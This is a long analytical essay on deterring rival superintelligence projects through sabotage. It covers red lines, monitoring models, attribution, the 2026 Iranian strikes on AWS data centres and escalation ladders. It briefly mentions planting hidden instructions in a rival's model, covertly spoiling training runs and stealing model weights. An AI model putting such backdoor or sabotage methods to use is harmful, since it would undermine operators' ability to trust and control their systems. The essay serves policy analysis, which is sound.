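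There may also be no clear moment when a company crosses the line, because AI becomes slightly more useful to AI researchers with each new model. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) calls this a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances in steps that each seem too small to be worth a confrontation.

Drawing the line earlier creates other difficulties. A system that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, so a line around dangerous research abilities would also cover models built for other purposes. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a finished model considerably with further training and better tools. Foreign spies would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance.

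Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if a recursion proved faster than the months to years they expect, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines, which would leave more margin. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Governments can clarify their positions in talks, and if talks fail, a state can use a small early attack to signal that its rival has gone too far. Delaney gives the example of Russian drones near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

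This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but in these examples the defender can wait for the damage and then decide how to respond. If a cyberattack blacked out half of the United States, the president would know it had happened. Under MAIM the defender has to act before the damage, so a vague line creates uncertainty for the defender as well as the attacker. The defender's intelligence chiefs would have to say that a rival's research was now autonomous enough to justify sabotage, and its leaders might prefer to wait another month.

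MAIM works best if a recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough to interrupt. If it takes six weeks, the danger is obvious but rivals hardly have time to respond. If it takes ten years, they have plenty of time, but they can copy each advance and may never fall far enough behind to justify an attack. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects something close to the slow case. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment will offer the chance of absolute dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja's "months to years" is in the range where MAIM works best, but they rely on projections of something that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

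### Seeing a project in time

A state can count a rival's data centres by satellite, but the count is an imperfect guide to how close the rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM depends too heavily on watching computing power, chips and buildings. Better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data might matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

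A government could also raise a false alarm. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a sprint towards superintelligence. False alarms could outnumber real ones even if the analysts were good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion. The analysts spot a real one 80 per cent of the time, and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be genuine. A government that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects. It would also weaken its threat, because a rival that expects sabotage whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

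Arnold expects the United States to find it harder to monitor China than China will find it to monitor the United States. When he wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, many with poor security, whereas leading Chinese companies work closely with a government that can keep its citizens under surveillance. Outsiders can learn something from the many models Chinese companies publish, but Beijing could also feed foreign spies false information to make its progress look slower than it was. A spy with enough access to report on a project's progress can often steal its methods too, so the other side has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

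Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself rather than on MAIM. Even if they are right, the threat of sabotage may not deter a rival, because a government that thinks it can hide its project will think sabotage less likely.

MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to admit inspectors, but without inspectors a state can't tell when to carry it out. The state might therefore have to threaten something other than the suspect project, such as ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI.

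Iraq is a partial precedent for using threats to obtain inspections. In November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, it readmitted UN weapons inspectors. They found no active weapons programmes, but the United States invaded anyway, and its own search afterwards found no stockpiles. So a state can obtain inspections by threats before it knows what the inspectors will find, but if it is already convinced of the danger, it may not believe the inspectors. Forcing inspections on a nuclear power would be harder.

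Hendrycks and Khoja would have states rely on their own spying at first and move to agreed inspections later. This avoids the circularity if the early spying is good enough. Formal models can help determine how good it has to be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI paper, says only that stability would require "sufficient visibility and sabotage capability" on each side.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts numbers on this for a closely related case, in which countries have agreed to restrain their AI development and one of them considers advancing in secret. The cheating country has a window of w months in which to get away with it. Monitors make an average of m findings a month, so the probability that they catch the country in time is

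1 − e^(−mw).

Monitoring deters the country if

m ≥ ξ / w,

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting a secret advance is compared with continued cooperation. In the paper's main example, the country that is behind has a window of 12 months and a ξ of 0.383. The monitors then need about 0.032 findings a month, or roughly one every two and a half years. This gives them only a 32 per cent chance of catching the country in time, yet it is enough to deter.

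Such a low risk of getting caught is enough to deter the country in the example because it values cooperation. Compared with cooperating, it would lose about twice as much by cheating and getting caught as it would gain by cheating and getting away with it. Only a much higher risk of getting caught would deter a state that saw little benefit in mutual restraint.

In the same example, monitoring that is sufficient to deter the country would still fail to stop it 68 per cent of the time if it cheated anyway. To reduce this to 10 per cent, the monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as they need to deter it. If the window shrank from a year to a month, deterrence alone would require 12 times as many findings a month, which supports Abecassis's worry about a fast recursion. Faster detection can also burden the inspected countries so much that they refuse to join the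 agreement, and in some cases no level of monitoring is both high enough to deter and low enough for them to accept.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government which sees the danger in time could stop it for long, because the owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it, train the model at another site or divide the training among many smaller sites.

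According to MIRI, an attacker could corrupt a model during training, but developers track its performance closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy. An attacker could also use malware to destroy hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Stuxnet probably destroyed only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI argues that AI chips would be harder to destroy in large numbers, because they come in different designs and sit in data centres run by different companies, and the operators could switch off the power once they noticed the attack.

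Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises in which players represented the United States and China. They often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides then continued more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players' choices in a game are weak evidence of what governments would do. Still, mutual sabotage of this kind would slow both projects without necessarily reducing the leader's advantage.

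Delaney sees more scope for sabotage than this, partly because the chips are still so concentrated and costly to protect. An attacker might also plant hidden instructions in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The model would still work, but its owner would not dare to put it in charge of weapons, a serious problem for a state seeking military dominance through AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Early attacks show the rival how worried other states are. Threats against the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, may push it towards safer ones. If the rival protects its project against attack, it has less to spend on research. If it also refuses all talks and inspections, other states learn that its intentions are hostile.

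This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but it's a weaker claim than saying the threat will keep a rival from trying. It also creates a difficulty for the rest of the strategy, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to leave their projects open to attack, while every month a rival spends protecting its data centres makes the next attack less likely to work.

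#### Attribution and the will to act

The victim of sabotage may not know who attacked. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication, and they say nuclear deterrence works partly because it is clear who attacked. But as Hendrycks and Khoja replied, the basic threat of MAIM works even if the victim can't identify the attacker.

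Carrying out sabotage secretly may make the threat more believable, since a government that expects to escape blame has less to fear from acting. But a secret attack by Beijing would not work as a warning, because Washington would have to know who was objecting.

An attacker that expects to be found out has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats can deter. If that policy works, it may also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre, particularly if the attack would cut off power to other users. The United States could strengthen the deterrent by committing in advance to heavy retaliation, protecting its projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously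 riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Governments would also have to take the danger seriously enough to act. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, still did not find the threat of attack credible, partly because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He added that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might recognise the danger too late.

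Delaney has tried to estimate the chance that all the necessary steps would happen. He takes the case in which the United States leads:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
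| All three | about 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them would alter the total. At 80 per cent for each step, it would be 51 per cent. But the estimate shows how someone who finds each part of MAIM more likely than not can still expect the whole to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja might object that China would not have to attack if its threat were believable enough to keep the United States from ever starting to race. Delaney allows for this, but the American government would first have to believe that China was likely to attack and that it would back down itself if China did.

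#### Stronger AI on both sides

AI that is good at finding software flaws helps both the attacker and the defender. It can help a saboteur break into a data centre, adapt the attack to the machines inside and disguise where it came from. It can also help the data centre's owner find the same flaws first, check the code its researchers use and notice when a training run behaves strangely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect AI-driven surveillance to make covert sabotage harder. If AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer employees for a foreign agency to bribe or threaten.

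The owner has two advantages. It can inspect its own code and equipment freely, and if it leads in AI, it can use its best model for defence before anyone else has a comparable model for attack. During a successful recursion, this second advantage would grow every week, so the rival would have less chance of breaking in even as it had more reason to try. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack.

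The rival could respond by breaking in early and leaving hidden access, although the owner's AI might find it. The rival could also attack things the developer doesn't control, such as power grids, cooling equipment and small suppliers, which often run old software that nobody can update quickly. Better AI could therefore shift sabotage from the model to the electricity supply, where it would harm more people. It is hard to say which side would gain overall, but a government should not assume that today's sabotage methods will still work once a recursion has started.

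### What a sabotaged state would lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all at RAND, argued in a 2025 commentary that the threat of sabotage might not deter a rival even if sabotage would work. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. They wrote, in a sentence that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that giving up would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If that is true, a state might as well go ahead with its project.

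The following numbers are an illustration. Let restraint be worth 0 to a state, success 100, and loss of control −100. If loss of control has a probability of 10 per cent, a project that nobody interferes with is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80.

If a rival sabotages the project, the state loses k, which covers the wasted spending and any further damage. With s as the probability that sabotage works, racing is worth

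80 × (1 − s) − ks.

The threat deters the state only if this is below zero, which means that s must be greater than 80 / (80 + k).

If sabotage would make the state lose little beyond the project, k might be 5, and sabotage would have to work more than 94 per cent of the time to deter it. If k is 50, because the state would also lose a generation of chips and part of its economy, 62 per cent is enough. The table also shows the thresholds for other beliefs about loss of control.

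| Probability of loss of control | Value of racing without sabotage | Sabotage must succeed more than (k = 5) | Sabotage must succeed more than (k = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 94% | 62% |
| 30% | 40 | 89% | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A state that puts the chance of losing control at 50 per cent expects to gain nothing from racing, so any chance of sabotage would deter it, but it would hardly need the threat. The threat is needed more against a government that is confident of keeping control, which is also the hardest kind to deter. Persuading leaders that a recursion might escape their control could therefore do as much to deter racing as building better cyberweapons.

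The RAND objection is strongest when k is small. MIRI draws the same conclusion from its doubts about sabotage. If attacks on a project can only delay it, the deterring state would have to threaten wider harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Doing so would raise k, but it would also replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. The threat would also be less believable, because the deterring state would suffer from that war too.

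The calculation is also too favourable to MAIM in one way, because it treats a sabotaged project as permanently ended. Suppose the state could rebuild and had a one-in-four chance of still gaining the 80. The sabotaged project would then be worth 20 minus k. If k is 5, this is positive, so even sabotage that was certain to succeed would not deter the state. If k is 50, the success rate needed for deterrence rises from 62 to 73 per cent.

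A state is harder to deter if it fears domination by its rival. If it expects to be dominated whether it holds back or loses its project to sabotage, and values that outcome at −60, the gain from a successful race is 140 instead of 80. To deter it, sabotage then has to work more than 97 per cent of the time if k is 5, or 74 per cent if k is 50. Even a government that puts loss of control at 50 per cent would now be deterred only if sabotage worked more than 92 or 55 per cent of the time, respectively. Restraint is worth 0 only if the state believes that its rival will hold back too, or that somebody will stop the rival. MAIM therefore depends on both sides finding the threat believable.

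Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a government would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the response they describe, which could go well beyond the loss of one project. In the illustration, this means they think k is large. That is plausible if an attack would begin a series of escalating confrontations, since states make some effort to avoid those. MIRI also notes that leaders are often averse to risk, and might decline a gamble that looked good on average if it would probably waste a huge investment. But it adds that fear of a rival could lead them to take the gamble. The RAND objection therefore holds for the mildest forms of sabotage, but weakens as the expected response becomes more dangerous to both sides.

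### Formal models of sabotage

Calculations of this form are standard in deterrence theory. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which is about coalitions rather than AI, models an adversary that attacks whenever its expected payoff is above zero. A coalition that is better able to inflict losses on the adversary deters it in more cases. The coalition's voting rules determine whether it responds, so the adversary has to estimate how likely its members are to agree. If several states jointly threatened to sabotage an AI project but had to agree before acting, their rival would have to make the same estimate.

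*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike brings a prize V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, with probability π, and a disaster costing D if it does not. It also has a fixed cost, I. The strike breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so the prize has to be at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and the chance of success is one in ten, the prize would have to be worth 9,100 to justify the risk. A larger disaster or a more secure arsenal raises that figure, which is why fear of nuclear war is a deterrent.

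In the paper's model of an AI race, a greater disaster (a higher D) gives a state no more reason to wait, because waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely when a rival may cause one anyway. The model assumes that no state can credibly threaten a second strike. MAIM is meant to replace that threat with sabotage. If a state that waits can also stop its rival, waiting does reduce the danger, so the model's result counts against MAIM only to the extent that sabotage is unreliable.

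*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models sabotage between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the situation less stable.

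Root's result supports the forecast that states will interfere with one another's projects, but it gives little reason to hope that the threat of sabotage alone will restrain them. The players in his game sabotage each other, and if the threat had deterred them, there would have been nothing to sabotage. This is especially disappointing because the game has repeated rounds, and repetition can help players cooperate, as it did under some conditions in the earlier RAND model by Abraham and her co-authors.

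Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds risks that accumulate and fall on both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and misaligned systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the illustration above, a higher estimate of the risk of losing control also reduced the amount of sabotage needed, in one case to nothing. If both governments came to believe that a recursion was likely to escape their control, each would mainly want proof that the other had stopped, and sabotage would be a way to punish cheating.

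## Attacks on data centres as a way to stop a rival

A government that doubts its hackers could stop a rival's AI project might consider bombing the data centres. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, called such ideas irresponsible in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, but said they were taking hold in capitals around the world. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. In August Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, discussed American strikes on Chinese data centres.

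### The CNAS report and the headlines

CNAS published the report on 27 August. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, which would make it hard for a government to know which choices it faces.

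None of the report's nine recommendations calls for an attack, and only one concerns forcible intervention. The report recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models, which any decision to intervene would depend on, and diplomatic channels with allies and with China.

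The report says a state that was behind could hack the leader's systems or send people to sabotage them. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls bombs and missiles "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He adds that conventional munitions could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

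At an online event on 3 September, Stokes discussed the report and said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He compared this to an earlier generation of officials learning how nuclear weapons worked before deciding what to do about them.

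Stokes wants officials to consider strikes, including preventive ones before China has AGI, along with the alternatives and the risk of a general war. TechRadar's headline misrepresented this as advice to bomb China. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, was closer to his position. An exercise could persuade officials that no strike would work, but it could also leave them with a list of targets and more confidence in striking them.

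In China, the *Global Times* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its commentary noted that one of CNAS's founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and suggested that Stokes's ideas could reach official policy the same way. An article from the Chinese news site Guancha, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres"), objected that a technology nobody had yet built was becoming a reason to attack civilian sites. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, similarly said it would be the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of how someone might or might not use them in the future.

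Hartung's objection applies to any preventive attack, but it is especially strong for data centres because the same building can serve chatbot customers and train a dangerous model. TechRadar also asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reasons. American models are currently ahead, so a rule that allowed states to bomb whoever was closest to AGI would make the United States the first target.

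### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On Saturday 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against several Gulf states. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on Sunday 1 March, and that another drone landed near one of its sites in Bahrain and damaged it, as reported in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

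Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit its data centres in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. It later described structural damage and disrupted power. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reported that fire suppression systems also caused water damage in some cases.

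AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres, so that one zone can fail without stopping the others. The attack took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. About 60 services failed. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the outages affected banking and payments, and that people in the region had trouble ordering taxis and food.

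On 2 March Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that services were still disrupted on 11 March, so the disruption lasted at least ten days. It also reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the American military used it. Amazon said that site was the only one of the three that no drone hit directly.

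It is unclear whether the attack did any military harm. The American military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose any effect on its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The public evidence therefore does not support TechRadar's statement that the strikes knocked American warfighting systems offline.

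The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. The attack supported part of the argument that AI projects are hard to protect, because a few drones disabled buildings designed to withstand equipment failures and power cuts. Fire and water added to the damage. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to such an attack on US soil, because the United States does not formally classify the data centre industry as critical infrastructure.

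The strikes are much weaker evidence about an attack on China. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting one. It hit small countries without nuclear weapons that were also defending their airports, ports and cities. An American attack on a data centre in mainland China would have to get past a great power's air defences, and the president would have to expect a nuclear-armed government to respond. The damaged sites were also not known to be training a frontier model. Bank customers notice an outage within minutes, but a developer whose training run stops can resume it from a saved copy at another site.

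### What a strike would destroy

A successful strike would wreck chips, power equipment and cooling systems, but it would probably leave most of the project's knowledge intact. A trained AI model is a file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A careful developer keeps copies in several places, and engineers can copy their code too. Most researchers don't work inside the data centre, so they would survive unless the attacker set out to kill them. Beall lists the assassination of leading AI researchers among the threats the United States should prepare for.

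Losing the chips could still matter a great deal, because a state that kept the model but lost most of its chips could run far fewer AI researchers at once.

How much an attack would help the attacker depends on its timing. If the United States attacked before China had AGI, it might prevent the decisive training run, but it would have to guess what that run would produce. If it waited until China had AGI, it would have better evidence, but Chinese engineers could already have copied the model, and the model might have helped them find ways to run it on fewer chips. Stokes's exercise would have to deal with this tradeoff between effectiveness and evidence.

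The attacker would also have to find enough of the chips. Beall contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radioactive traces. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which he says are available in dozens of facilities around the world. Not all of these facilities could train the most advanced models, because that requires a great many chips with very fast connections between them. But a government in an emergency could take chips from commercial users and move them.

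Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 20 per cent of a country's AI chips. Destroying the project's own data centres would leave 80 per cent, four times as many as it needs. To leave too few, an attacker would have to destroy more than 80 per cent of the country's chips. If it destroyed 95 per cent, the country could restart the project after adding chips equal to 15 per cent of its original stock. That would take three months at 5 per cent a month, or 15 months at 1 per cent a month.

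How quickly a country recovers from an attack on its data centres depends more on the supply of new chips than on construction time. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had set up a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in a disused factory in Memphis. xAI could buy the chips it needed, but China is short of advanced chips, so it would probably take longer than the United States to recover from the same proportional loss. An attacker could prolong the delay by bombing chip factories or each new data centre, but it would then be fighting a long air campaign.

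A delay is also more valuable to an attacker that continues its own project. If American research ran at ten times normal speed, delaying China by six months would give the United States time to make five years of ordinary progress. Beijing would then have good reason to see the attack as part of a bid for dominance, even if Washington said it was acting to prevent a loss of control. The United States could make its explanation more believable by halting its own project at the same time, but it would then give up the extra progress.

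### How long attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme offers the best record of what repeated sabotage and bombing can do to a technology project that a government is determined to continue. Officials and outside experts have disagreed about almost every delay, partly because attackers and defenders have reasons to exaggerate.

| Attack | Main damage | Estimated delay | What Iran did next |
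|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | Up to two years according to US officials, much less according to some experts | Replaced the centrifuges and increased its output |
| Explosion at Natanz, April 2021 | The power supply and many centrifuges | At least nine months according to intelligence officials | Began enriching uranium to 60 per cent within a week |
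| Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | A few months in an early US assessment, up to two years according to the Pentagon, "many years" according to Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Suspended cooperation with international inspectors |

Bombing did not clearly delay Iran's nuclear programme for longer than malware did. The Pentagon's estimate for the June 2025 strikes is about the same as the highest American estimate for Stuxnet, although the strikes destroyed far more equipment. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission claimed a much longer delay in a statement that the White House circulated, but it gave no figure, and both governments had taken part in the strikes. Stuxnet also didn't start a war, whereas the strikes were part of one.

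The 2021 explosion at Iran's enrichment plant is especially relevant to data centres because it worked mainly by cutting the power. It damaged the centrifuges, but it also gave Iran a reason to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further work to reach weapons grade. A government whose AI project had lost its electricity might likewise restart it with fewer precautions.

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors could not establish afterwards where all of it was. Like a trained model, the stock was the product of years of work, and Iran could keep it away from the plant that made it. But uranium is heavy and radioactive, and it cannot be copied as a model can. Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists that month, but officials still disagreed about whether the attacks had set the programme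 back by months or years. Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

If an attack delayed an AI project by a similar amount, the delay could matter more than it did in Iran. Delaney counted six months as enough for sabotage to succeed, and most estimates for Iran are at least that long. Six months is a small part of Iran's decades-long nuclear programme, but a recursion might take less than six months from start to finish. However, Iran had only a few enrichment plants, while a large country has many places to put chips. Attackers also had years to study Iran's plants and could attack them again, whereas a government facing a recursion might have only a few weeks to find the right buildings.

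### Data centres abroad

Companies are also building large data centres outside their home countries. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, as much as several nuclear reactors produce. Beall thought the United States might need 20 more such deals if the right security measures were in place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

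Iranian drones can easily reach a data centre in the Gulf, but not one in Texas. An attacker may also expect a weaker response to a strike in the Gulf. If Iran bombed an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi rather than one in Virginia, it would be attacking the UAE's territory, and Washington would have to decide how far to treat that as an attack on the United States. The strikes of March 2026 did not test whether the response would be weaker, because the United States and Iran were already fighting.

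Building more data centres in more countries would make it harder for a rival to destroy most of a company's chips at once. But the host country would suffer much of the harm from an attack, as bank customers in the UAE found, and it might have no say in the project that made the site a target. Some hosts may therefore ask for American air defences or a formal promise of protection before they agree to a very large data centre.

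Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. An American strike on data centres in China would not affect those chips, and bombing the foreign sites would mean attacking a third country. Washington could instead press the sites' owners to cancel the contracts, and would have considerable influence over any owner that wanted to keep buying American chips.

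## How sabotage could escalate and how escalation could be stopped

A government would probably try something milder before bombing a rival's data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to share an escalation ladder, and they sketch an example that starts with spying and ends close to general war.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, hacking employees' phones, spying on buildings |
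| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants over networks, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

### What the victim would see on each rung

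A victim of espionage often learns about it months later, if at all. Russian hackers spent much of 2020 inside the networks of several US government departments before a security company noticed. Even a victim that finds an intruder can't easily tell a spy from a saboteur, because a hacker who can read files can often delete them too. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks, apparently so they could disrupt those services in a crisis. A government that found foreign hackers inside its leading AI company would want to throw them out and hide the project better. Its rival, knowing less about the project, would then have more reason to assume the worst about it.

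After covert sabotage, the victim may know only that a training run has gone badly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. The developer might blame its own engineers and start again, or suspect the wrong country and retaliate against it. Stealing model weights is at the same level of escalation, although it damages nothing. A victim could easily see the theft as an attempt to win the race rather than stop it, and respond by speeding up.

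Even when a cyberattack is overt, its purpose may be unclear. If one shut down a power station supplying a large data centre, officials would have to decide within hours whether the attacker was objecting to an AI project or preparing for war. They would be tempted to retaliate against the suspected attacker's data centres, and perhaps to move their own project to hidden sites and speed it up.

Physical attacks are easier to attribute, especially if a missile's flight path shows where it came from. But the people tracking a missile cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear, and they have to advise their leaders before it lands. Afterwards the public would know about the attack, so a leader who might have kept quiet about a ruined training run would be under pressure to retaliate.

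At the last stage of escalation, the victim knows it is at war but not what would end the war. The attacker might be willing to stop as soon as the AI project did. A government that had lost many of its data centres, and perhaps some power stations and ports, might not believe this and might use its remaining forces before it lost them too.

An attack can also escalate further than the attacker intended. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Malware designed to spoil one training run could likewise spread to hospital or bank networks, and the target country's government would then see a much broader attack than its rival had approved.

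### How an unintended war could start

#### A closing window

A government may attack early because it expects an attack to be harder later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts the probability that a rival's project will lead to dominance at p, and the loss if this happens at 100. Attacking costs it 30, mostly because of the risk of war, and an attack today would stop the project 70 per cent of the time. Its expected loss if it attacks today is

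30 + 30p.

If it waits three months, it will find out whether the project is dangerous, and it can attack only if it is. But suppose that by then the rival will have spread its chips over many sites, so that an attack would work only 30 per cent of the time. The expected loss from waiting is

(30 + 70)p = 100p.

Attacking today is better if p, the probability that the project is dangerous, is above about 43 per cent, so the government might bomb a project that it thought was probably harmless. If an attack would work just as well in three months, the expected loss from waiting would be only 60p, which is less than the 30 + 30p from attacking today unless the government is certain of the danger. Anything that keeps a later attack possible therefore gives governments a reason to wait for better evidence.

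Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of this thinking from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Governments can evidently consider a preventive attack and then decide to live with the danger, although a rival's superintelligence might frighten them more than its first bomb.

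#### False alarms and ordinary failures

Warning systems make mistakes even when detecting something as distinctive as a missile. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show a large Soviet attack, and bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the warning was false. The officers could check the displays against radar and satellite data, but a government watching for an intelligence recursion would have less evidence to check a warning against.

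Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how such a mistake could lead to war. One state starts hiding its work on advanced AI, and its rival wrongly concludes that an ordinary data centre is training the most powerful system yet. To uphold deterrence, the rival considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk nuclear escalation.

A state can also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, its engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware. A saboteur who made failures 20 per cent more frequent would have added about 84. That is too many to attribute to chance, but a bad batch of chips could have the same effect. Engineers would normally look for the bad batch. But if a rival had publicly threatened to sabotage the project, security officials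 would have reason to suspect sabotage, and might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

#### Nuclear forces

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to strain nuclear deterrence even without sabotage. Autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly, and better intelligence could make missiles and submarines easier to find. A government that merely believes its rival can do these things may put its forces on higher alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Faster military decisions would also leave less time to catch errors or call the other side.

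Attacks on data centres could add to this strain if armed forces rely on commercial AI. Suppose a data centre trains a developer's next model and also runs software that helps interpret warning data. An attacker that wanted only to stop the training might also disable part of the country's warning system, and the victim would have to consider whether a nuclear strike was coming. Governments could reduce this danger without a treaty by running nuclear warning and command systems on separate computers.

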